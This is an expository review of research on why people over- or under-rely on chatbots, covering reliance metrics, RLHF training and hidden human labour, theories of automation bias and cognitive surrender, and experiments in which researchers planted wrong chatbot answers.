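# Why users trust chatbots too much, and what hidden human labour does to views of AI

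## What overreliance is, and who works behind a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text how texts tend to continue. Its developer has then trained the model further to be useful in conversation. People ask chatbots about homework, symptoms, contracts and broken code. Most of the answers are good, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read just as fluently as the right ones.

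Overreliance means acting on a chatbot's wrong answer or giving it a job it cannot do well. Underreliance means rejecting a correct answer and doing worse without it. Both errors are older than chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley named them misuse and disuse in 1997, and *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the automatic navigation failed. At some paper mills, operators refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

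Chatbots also depend on a lot of human work that users rarely see. People write example answers, judge the model's answers and try to provoke bad ones. Critics say that hiding this work makes AI look more capable and independent than it is. This is relevant to overreliance because users need some idea of what a chatbot does by itself to decide how far to rely on it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trusting a chatbot means believing it will give good answers. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case using the answer. Lee and See connect the two through a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions if circumstances allow. Trust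 and reliance therefore don't always match. An operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on, and a chatbot user with serious doubts may still use its answer because a deadline is ten minutes away.

Because trust and reliance differ, they need different measures. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, recommends rating scales for trust and observed behaviour for reliance. Researchers who measure both often find that the two don't match. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had a group of 37 students discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model. The researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question,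 the students still followed the model 61% of the time, though in a survey afterwards they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. The 61% measures reliance rather than overreliance, because the model's advice on the fifth question could be correct. Each student had also felt least sure about that question, which may explain much of their reliance on the model.

Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) likewise thought poorly of AI's competence but relied on it heavily, partly because a chatbot is socially easier to approach than a human expert. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that changing the task can change how much people rely on AI without changing how much they say they trust it. Whether users follow wrong answers and whether they report high trust are therefore separate findings, and one can't safely be inferred from the other. A user who reports high trust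 may also be correct, if the chatbot is right nearly every time.

Ideally, users have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy. Lee and See break this into three parts. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is how closely the level of trust matches the level of ability. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes, and specificity is whether trust follows the separate functions of a system and its changes over time. For example, a user might trust a chatbot at 80% for everything when it is right 99% of the time on spelling and 61% of the time on local bus routes. Her trust matches its average accuracy on an even mix of the two tasks, but she trusts it too little on spelling and too much on bus routes.

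In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) applied these ideas to language models in a survey of 192 people. One respondent trusted ChatGPT completely when an error would not matter, and at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. It is sensible to risk less reliance on ChatGPT when errors matter, but this is not quite calibration, because higher stakes do not by themselves make an answer less accurate.

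### A hundred answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user does not know which are which.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| User rejects | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

She accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, so her overreliance rate is 75%. She rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, so her underreliance rate is 5%. Her overall acceptance rate of 91% is not enough to work out either figure, because another user could reach the same 91% by accepting all 80 right answers and 11 wrong ones. That user's overreliance rate would be 55%, and their underreliance rate would be zero.

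*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, the same measure as the 91% in the example, which cannot show on its own whether reliance was appropriate. Thirteen reported overreliance, and only eight reported underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also calls underreliance understudied and warns that it can do as much harm as overreliance.

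The table leaves out what the user thought before she asked. Say that every question has two possible answers and that she wrote down her own first. On 15 of the 20 questions that the chatbot got wrong, she had been right. She gave up her correct answer on 10 of these and kept it on 5. On the remaining 5 she had already made the same mistake as the chatbot, so its advice changed nothing. On 30 of the 80 questions that the chatbot got right, she had been wrong, and she switched to the correct answer on 26. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios that count only cases like these, where the person and the machine start out disagreeing:

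$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{26}{26+4} = 87\% \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{5}{5+10} = 33\%$$

The first ratio is how often she accepted a correction she needed, and the second is how often she kept her own answer when she should have. She would have scored 65 out of 100 alone, and the chatbot would have scored 80. With the chatbot's help, she scores 81. A person can therefore have an overreliance rate of 75% and still do much better with a chatbot than alone.

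Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think that the usual definition is confused for roughly this reason. It blames people for accepting a wrong answer even when they had no means of spotting it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

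Here *a* is the final decision, and the two *y* terms are the AI's recommendation and the human's own first answer. A person overrelies if this number is higher than it would be for a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. In the example, the user and the chatbot disagreed 45 times, and she sided with it in 36 of those cases, or 80%. If she had no way to tell when the chatbot was right, her best policy was to side with it all 45 times, because it was right in 30. In that case she relied on it too *little*, and her one-point lead over the chatbot was luck. If she could tell perfectly when it was right, the ideal level was 30 out of 45, or 67%, and she relied on it too much.

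Guo and colleagues therefore separate the points people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom overall from those they lose by following it on the wrong occasions. An intervention can easily change the first kind of loss without changing the second. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments from the photographs and from the technical specifications. When the two matched, these participants followed the advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that a match made the advice no more likely to be correct.

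The simple rate of 15/20 is useful because it measures how often a wrong answer gets through, but it needs the chatbot's accuracy beside it. If the same user had a better chatbot that made 2 mistakes in 100 answers, a 75% rate would let through one or two errors instead of fifteen. But Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that the remaining errors of a more capable system are harder to notice, so the rate itself may rise. They also point out that the table is a poor fit for much of what chatbots produce, since a page of advice can be sound in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and a user may adopt half of it. For such uses, they would look at whether the person reached the goal and whether relying on the model helped.

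### How a chatbot is made

A developer begins by collecting text. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that it trained its Claude 4 models on public web pages, material from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. So people are involved from the start, though most of them wrote without a chatbot in mind. Others produce data on request. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe tasks in which workers record themselves reading aloud or upload photographs of their own rooms.

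The model learns from this material to predict the next piece of a text. It gets most of its knowledge this way, but at this stage it may well answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So annotators write example requests with good replies, and the developer trains the model to produce similar replies.

Writing good replies is slow, and judging them is quicker. In the next step raters see two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

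$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person will read.

In preference training, the chatbot's model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty if the model drifts too far from where it started. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score predicts what raters will like, so it reflects accuracy only as far as raters can recognise it, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that raters often prefer answers that sound confident. Developers now also let models do some of the comparing, and a program can often check answers in mathematics and code directly.

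Before release, red-teamers deliberately try to make the model give dangerous or false answers. After release, raters check samples of its output, and ordinary users judge its answers too. Williams and Miceli count clicking ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as unpaid work, because it gives companies feedback they would otherwise have to buy. Anthropic says that the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and bug reports.

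### Training-time work and run-time work

Everything in that account is training-time work, in which people teach or test the model before a release or between releases. They don't answer users' questions as they come in. If annotators have shown a model how to solve equations, and it then solves new ones without help, it can solve equations. It would be wrong to say that it learned to do so unaided, but having been taught by people doesn't make the ability less real.

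In run-time work, by contrast, a person performs or completes the task while the customer believes a machine is doing it. Williams and Miceli cite research on workers in Madagascar who watched security-camera feeds day and night and picked out anomalies, while the seller described the cameras as AI-powered. The customers may have received good alerts, but they learned nothing from them about what the software could do.

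A simple way to separate the cases is to ask whether the product would still work without the workers. A finished chatbot would keep answering, though its next version may be worse. The Madagascar cameras would have kept filming, but nobody would have picked out the anomalies. In some products, people handle only the cases the software can't, and a buyer would need to know what share of cases that is. Williams and Miceli discuss both sorts of work as layers of one invisibility, which makes sense when the concern is how companies treat the workers, but someone deciding whether to believe in a capability needs to distinguish them.

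### What each kind of evidence can answer

To calculate an overreliance rate, a researcher has to know which answers were wrong and see what each person did with them. Controlled experiments allow both, and they can also show causes by changing one thing at a time, but they are less realistic. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and 7 only simulated the AI.

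Conversation logs show how people really use chatbots, but they omit most other evidence of reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) classified what users did next in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. It counted a user as accepting an answer if she carried on without visibly questioning it, even though she might have looked it up in another window. The logs do not record clicks on sources, searches elsewhere or what users believed. Surveys can cover both belief and checking, but they depend on people knowing and admitting their own habits.

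Theories suggest why people fail to check and why hidden work might mislead them. Researchers can use them to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how common it is. Studies of raters' judgements can show which kinds of answer training rewards, while measuring how those answers affect users requires separate experiments. Data workers can best describe their own tasks and working conditions, though most see only a small piece of any model and cannot measure its abilities. An exposed product is proof that one company used people where it advertised a machine, but not evidence of how many others do the same.

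## Theories of excessive trust and of hidden work

Engineers and psychologists tried to explain misplaced trust in machines long before chatbots existed. They studied pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, who worked with equipment that did one job and usually did it well. Many of their conclusions also apply to chatbots. Unlike that equipment, chatbots talk and will answer almost anything, and newer theories start from these differences.

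### Lessons from older automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A pilot makes an error of commission if he shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning, and an error of omission if he misses a failing engine because the system gave no warning. A chatbot user makes an error of commission by copying out an invented court case, and an error of omission by signing a contract with a bad clause that the chatbot's summary left out. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission. An experiment that counts accepted wrong answers will miss omissions unless the researcher also marks incomplete answers as wrong.

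Parasuraman and Riley attribute poor monitoring partly to circumstances, such as the operator's workload, the machine's reliability and how clearly it displays its state. A busy operator may well miss a failure if the machine has worked all week and the screen barely changes when something goes wrong. Chatbots display their failures poorly, since a false sentence looks just like a true one.

Parasuraman and Riley traced underreliance largely to false alarms, which designers cause by overlooking how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and the alarm catches it but also goes off in 1% of the other 999. The operator hears about eleven alarms, ten of them false. She is right to doubt each one, but if she switches the alarm off, she will miss the real fault. They also used the term "automation abuse" for managers and designers who automate what they can and leave people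 with whatever remains. A modern case would be an office where a chatbot drafts 200 letters a day and one employee has to approve them all.

Lee and See distinguished three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine: its performance (how well it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). People also infer one from another, for example by concluding from good results that the method must be sound. New users have little record of performance to go on, so they may begin with purpose. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what the automation was for trusted it highly from the start. Someone who opens a chatbot that its maker advertises as an expert assistant is in much the same position.

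Evidence is mixed on whether people who trust a machine more check it less. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, and found almost no correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (r = 0.01). The survey measured each with a single question about the person's own habits, so it could have missed a weak link.

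### How an answer sounds

A patient who hears a doctor explain kidney disease has some reason to believe her, because it is hard to talk well about kidneys without knowing about them. Fluency is a much weaker sign of knowledge in a language model, which writes smoothly whether or not it has the facts right. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, think that users rely on it anyway. They describe a halo effect, in which one good quality, such as fluency or politeness, leads people to assume others, such as accuracy, and an authority bias, in which people assume a system is correct because it appears knowledgeable. Quick and consistent replies add to the impression.

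Anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting things with human qualities, could add another kind of trust. Lee and See point out that trust between people depends heavily on motives, including whether the other person has a reason to lie. Automation has no motives of its own, though it reflects those of its designers. A user who feels that a chatbot cares about her may therefore trust it in a way that its accuracy can't justify. Gulati and Oliver suggest seeing a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose goals the company sets. But they don't assume that greater human likeness always increases trust, since a face on the screen might make users feel watched and less willing to confide.

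Gulati and Oliver also claim that people trust chatbots more, sooner and less accurately than they trust factory machines. They base this on earlier research and ran no experiment of their own. One cause they list is that chatbots are useful, which is a good reason for trust if the answers are right. To isolate the effect of style, an experimenter has to keep the content fixed, change the wording, and count how many wrong and right answers people accept, because a confident tone may raise acceptance of both.

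### Aversion and appreciation

People don't always favour the machine. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people drop an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it does better than the human alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In algorithm appreciation, people give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. People's stated preferences don't reliably predict which will occur. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated ones.

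The two findings are compatible if aversion depends on seeing mistakes. People can see a forecasting program's errors as soon as the result comes in, but chatbot users usually don't find out what the correct answer was. They could go on appreciating a mediocre chatbot for months. Then noticing one silly mistake might put them off using it for things it does well.

### System 3

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. For example, if five machines make five parts in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 parts? The intuitive answer is 100 minutes, but a little thought shows that it is five. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI system does outside the person's brain. It can help the other two systems, for example by suggesting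 options for the person to think over, or replace them.

Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for cases where a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny and treats it as their own. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, the person hands over one piece of work, such as a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be more likely when people are short of time, know little about the subject, face a complex task or trust AI a lot. They expect people who surrender to reject few answers, give short justifications and be confident even when they are wrong. In their experiments with planted wrong answers, accuracy and confidence changed as expected, and participants who trusted AI more followed its errors more.

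Other researchers have begun to use the distinction between offloading and surrender. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned. It attributes this result to surrender because calculators and search engines saved students time without a similar loss of knowledge. That explanation is inferred from the pattern of results, and students who offloaded too many small steps might also learn less.

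In *Before You Think* (2026), Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues object that surrender is ordinary deference, like that of a patient who accepts a diagnosis she doesn't understand. They expect that Shaw and Nave would have got similar results with a confident human adviser in place of the chatbot. Shaw answers in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a human expert knows one field, isn't always available and shows doubt, whereas AI is always available and sounds confident about everything. His critics would call that a difference of degree. But they also cite an experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, so they can't assume that a human adviser would have the same effect.

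They also object that the theory only fits people who choose to consult a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews, for example, select and summarise information for someone who only meant to search. They find the idea of surrendering to a system of one's own mind contradictory, since surrender requires something outside oneself. They prefer a "System 0", a layer of AI that filters what people see before they start thinking and gradually becomes part of how they think. If they are right, the AI's influence should continue after people stop using it. They cite a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute in which people who had worked with a biased AI on simulated medical diagnoses kept making its errors when they worked without it. That is good evidence of a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that the AI became part of how they think, since people also carry over mistakes from a bad teacher.

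The division between the first two systems is also disputed. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls critical assumptions behind such models "poorly conceived", and Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, consider the flaws fatal. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the division is simplistic, but not much of their experimental work depends on it. If people follow advice at all, good advice will raise their accuracy and bad advice will lower it, however many systems they have. It is harder to establish that people accepted an answer *without thinking*, because someone who thought about it and found it convincing would type the same reply.

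Deferring to AI may also be sensible, as Shaw and Nave themselves say. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) treats this as a central obstacle to research, because following good advice is usually rational. The study therefore gave participants advice that was mostly wrong. The tool's reliability can't justify their deference, but participants who had no way to know it was unreliable may still have acted reasonably.

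### When checking is worth the trouble

On the cost-benefit account, people leave answers unchecked because checking costs time and effort and often finds nothing. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

$$q \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot for figures. Each wrong figure takes her 50 minutes to sort out later. Checking a figure takes 2 minutes and catches 60% of errors. If 10% of the figures are wrong, a check saves her an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × 50 = 3.0 minutes, so it is worth the 2 minutes. If only 2% are wrong, it saves 0.6 minutes and isn't worth it. Checking saves time overall only when the error rate is above 6.7%. The table shows what happens over 100 figures if she always chooses whichever option takes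 less time on average.

| Error rate | Average saving per check (minutes) | Cheaper policy | Errors that get through | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | Check everything | 4 of 10 | 400 |
| 6% | 1.8 | Check nothing | 6 of 6 | 300 |
| 2% | 0.6 | Check nothing | 2 of 2 | 100 |

When the chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, her overreliance rate rises from 40% to 100%, so more errors get through. She is still 100 minutes better off. It is therefore rational to accept some answers without checking them, and people may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

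The bookkeeper could only check fully or not at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the worker decide how long to look. The chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off, and the best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{q}{q^\dagger}\right)$$

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error when a draft contains one, and *q*† is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a missed error wastes 600 minutes, a repair takes 10, and *q*† is about 0.85%. At an error rate of 10%, the worker should check for about 12 minutes and would catch 92% of the errors. At 2%, she should check for about 4 minutes and would catch 58%. Either way, about 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. Until the AI's error rate falls below *q*†, improving the AI saves her time but doesn't make her finished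 work more accurate. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, which he has not tested on people.

How much people check depends on the error rate they *believe* in. If the bookkeeper thinks it is 2% when it is really 10%, she skips the checks, saves 200 minutes and loses 300 to the extra errors. If someone else has to fix the errors and only her own hours are recorded, she will look more productive. Checking too much also wastes time. If she checks everything when the real rate is 2%, she spends 240 minutes instead of 100. In Lijo's model, where people can check a little more or a little less, trusting the AI too much usually wastes more time than trusting it too little. Believing it to be ten times more accurate than it is can waste 33.5 minutes a task, compared with 7 for believing it ten times less accurate.

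Users can rarely know the AI's true error rate. By the method Lijo uses, the bookkeeper would have to check 44 figures in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below her break-even point. If she stops checking, she stops learning about the rate. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this problem. In its model, users who verify an answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked learn less and overestimate its quality. Users are also more likely to accept answers unchecked if their neighbours do. A habit of not checking that was reasonable at first could spread and persist after the AI had got worse at the task.

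The person who decides whether to check an AI's work may not be the one who bears the consequences of an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that this mismatch can lower the value of a worker's output even if she is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the AI is. If only 15 of the 50 lost minutes fall on the bookkeeper, a check at a 10% error rate saves her 0.9 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so she won't check even though her employer would want her to. Small differences in skill can also produce large differences in behaviour. With the full 50 minutes at stake, a person should check every figure if she catches 41% of errors, but none if she catches 39%.

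Researchers had expected people to catch more errors when an AI explained its answers, but mostly they didn't. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) drew on the cost-benefit account and suspected that reading the explanations had been about as much work as doing the task. In five experiments with mazes and 731 participants, they found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation easy to check. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced it.

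Unless researchers measure the effort of checking, they can explain any unchecked answer by supposing that the effort was too high, and no evidence could count against the theory that users skip checks rationally. A better test is to make checking nearly effortless and give errors serious consequences. Rational users should then catch almost every error they can, whereas people with a strong automation bias would still accept wrong answers.

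### Hidden workers and apparent autonomy

How often a user expects a chatbot to make mistakes depends partly on what she thinks it can do. Critics of the AI industry argue that companies distort users' beliefs about what chatbots can do by hiding the human workers involved.

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri popularised the term "ghost work" in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. They use it for paid tasks, often handed out one at a time through online platforms, that keep apps and AI systems running while customers assume software does everything. They don't expect automation to eliminate this work, because whenever software takes over one task, companies find new ones it can't quite do and hire people for those.

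Astra Taylor, a writer and filmmaker, coined "fauxtomation" in her 2018 essay *The Automation Charade*. She describes a restaurant customer who marvelled that an app had known his order would be ready early. The worker at the counter told him she had sent the message herself. Taylor's main concern is that exaggerating automation makes workers look replaceable and weakens their position. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use "heteromation" for computer systems that leave essential tasks to people, for little or no pay, while someone else takes the profit. This can include customers who serve themselves and players whose games produce useful data. Of the three terms, only "fauxtomation" implies that the machine does less than it seems to, since ghost work and heteromation could exist behind a machine that does everything its maker claims.

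Banerjee and Hamza (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines*. They describe people who draw boxes around pedestrians, transcribe speech and decide whether a phrase is harassment. An industry estimate put the number of these workers in India alone at about 70,000 in 2021. They conclude that hiding such work makes AI look autonomous and spares customers from seeing how it harms the workers. They document the work and the marketing but don't measure what users believe.

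Hiding human work could plausibly mislead people about what a program can do. Lee and See observed that people infer how a machine works from how well it performs. If hidden workers correct a program's mistakes before the customer sees them, she will credit the program with the workers' accuracy. She may then rely on it where nobody is correcting it.

This explanation fits run-time work, where people complete the task themselves, but not training-time work, which includes most of what Banerjee and Hamza describe. When annotators draw boxes around pedestrians in old photographs, a model learns from them to find pedestrians in new ones. A tester can check this ability by giving the model photographs that no annotator has labelled and letting it work without human help. If it passes, the ability is real, and the annotators' work partly explains where it came from. The same applies to chatbots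 and the people who write and rate answers for them.

Training-time work may still affect trust in another way. Banerjee and Hamza say that annotators who label behaviour as "suspicious" have to apply the standards of distant clients. The resulting alert reproduces somebody's contestable judgement, so a user who trusts it as a neutral measurement does so for a bad reason. But telling her about the annotators might not make her more careful. If she learned that doctors had rated a chatbot's medical answers, she might well trust the chatbot more.

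### Predictions to test

- If automation bias is at work, people who see a wrong answer will do worse than people working alone, even with the contrary evidence on the same screen. High stakes and easy checks won't cure it.
- If people judge by style, they will accept the same wrong answer more often when it sounds fluent, expert or human.
- If algorithm aversion applies to chatbots, seeing a mistake will reduce later reliance by more than the same mistake from a human adviser would. Users who never learn of the mistake won't change.
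- Cognitive surrender should leave people quick to accept an answer, poor at justifying it and confident when it is wrong. If a confident human adviser has the same effect, there is little need for a System 3.
- If AI becomes part of how people think, as the System 0 theory has it, they will keep making its errors after they stop using it.
- On the cost-benefit account, people will catch more errors when errors cost them more or checking costs them less. Explanations will help only if they make checking easier.
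- People who know that errors are rare will catch a smaller share of them. If they believe errors are rarer than they are, they will also finish sooner and make more mistakes.
- If hidden run-time work inflates trust, customers who don't know about it will rate the software as more capable than those who do, and will rely on it more when the workers are gone.
- If hiding training-time work inflates trust as well, telling users about annotators and raters will lower it. The model's score on new problems, with no people helping, will stay the same either way.

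## Experiments with planted wrong answers

Researchers can measure overreliance by planting errors. They instruct a chatbot to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, choosing which at random, and count how often people accept its answers. Because the two sets of questions are otherwise the same on average, the difference in people's results must come from the chatbot's answers.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

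Shaw and Nave tested their idea of cognitive surrender in three such experiments, with 1,372 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Everyone got seven short puzzles that, like the one about machines and parts, each had an intuitive wrong answer and a right answer that took some thought. The survey page included a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

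The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others opened the chat window on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Across all the experiments, people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it in 73.2% of cases. They rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but made a different mistake in the other 7.1%.

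All of these rates leave out the puzzles on which people never asked. In the first experiment, participants opened the window on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, and they followed that answer 79.8% of the time when they did. They therefore followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). People who chose to ask probably differed from those who didn't. Participants who trusted AI more opened the window more often, and someone who had already worked out the answer had little reason to open it. If the wrong answer had appeared on every screen, people might have rejected it more often.

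The follow rate also overstates the harm, because the planted errors were ones that people make on their own. Participants without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, and many of those who accepted the chatbot's intuitive but wrong answer would have given it anyway. Comparing accuracy with and without a chatbot avoids this problem. The last two columns of the table include people who did not open the chat window.

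| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. The chatbot could hardly mislead people on puzzles where they didn't open the chat window, so nearly all of that loss must have come from the 52.8% where they did. On those puzzles, accuracy fell by about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points. For every 100 wrong answers people asked for, they followed about 80 and got about 27 puzzles wrong that they would otherwise have solved. The same calculation for right answers gives a gain of about 46 puzzles per 100. In the second experiment, participants who hardly used the chatbot did about as well as those working without one, which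 supports the assumption that an unopened chat window has little effect.

Oddly, then, a chatbot that was wrong half the time still helped. People who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, against 46% for people who didn't. If they had gone on using it in the same way, its error rate *q* could have risen to 64% before they would have been better off without it:

$$25.2\,(1-q) = 14.3\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 64\%$$

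The puzzles were so hard that a chatbot with 50% accuracy did slightly better than people did. But participants had no sense of which of its answers were wrong. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, and those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 32.6%, while participants with unlimited time solved 46.9%. Hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right but only 12.1% when it was wrong, as they had very little chance of catching its mistakes.

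In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they asked the chatbot for, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just trusting it less. The same people got both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't show whether they improved because the money gave them a reason to think harder or because the feedback also taught them that the chatbot was unreliable.

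The improvement looks smaller when compared with what these participants could do alone. The bonus and feedback raised their unaided accuracy to 64.2%, but they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot gave wrong answers. That drop of 19 points was larger than the other group's 12. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign that motivated people lost less, and their higher unaided accuracy left more room for a drop. Overall, they solved 63.3% of the puzzles with the chatbot available and 64.2% without it, so the chatbot did not improve their accuracy.

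Some people were much easier to mislead than others. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI, and about four times lower for each standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so the ratings may partly reflect how the session went.

### With a search engine one click away

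Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, but ordinary chatbot users can open another tab to check an answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne allowed this in *The Decision to Verify*. They showed 199 online participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page and a web search button below it. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, initially gave right answers to three questions and wrong answers to the other three. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the planted error was Asian elephants. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

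Participants mostly checked everything or nothing. 82 of them looked something up on ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to how much they checked. People who check selectively try to focus on the doubtful answers, but here the wrong answers looked no more doubtful than the right ones, so participants followed their habits instead. The cost-benefit account can explain such a split if people start with very different beliefs about how often chatbots make mistakes.

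The results on trust fit that explanation. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. Each standard deviation increase in trust roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but it also raised the odds of accepting a right one by about 70%. Because the chatbot was wrong so often, the two effects cancelled out over all six questions, and trust had no measurable effect on accuracy. With a chatbot that was usually right, the trusting participants would probably have done better than the sceptical ones. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust that participants had before the task, but they also asked about it afterwards, when a participant who had just caught the chatbot in three mistakes might have given it a lower rating.

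Some participants also relied on the chatbot too little. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which helped them when it was wrong but hurt them when it was right. They rated how hard the question was for the chatbot after choosing their own answer, so some may have been justifying that choice.

Participants who visited more ordinary websites to check the chatbot's answers were no more accurate. The researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict, so participants may well have stopped once they found a page that agreed with the chatbot. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers suggest this as a strategy, but the evidence for it is weak. Individual participants did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than they usually did, so people who use several AI tools may simply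 be better at this sort of task.

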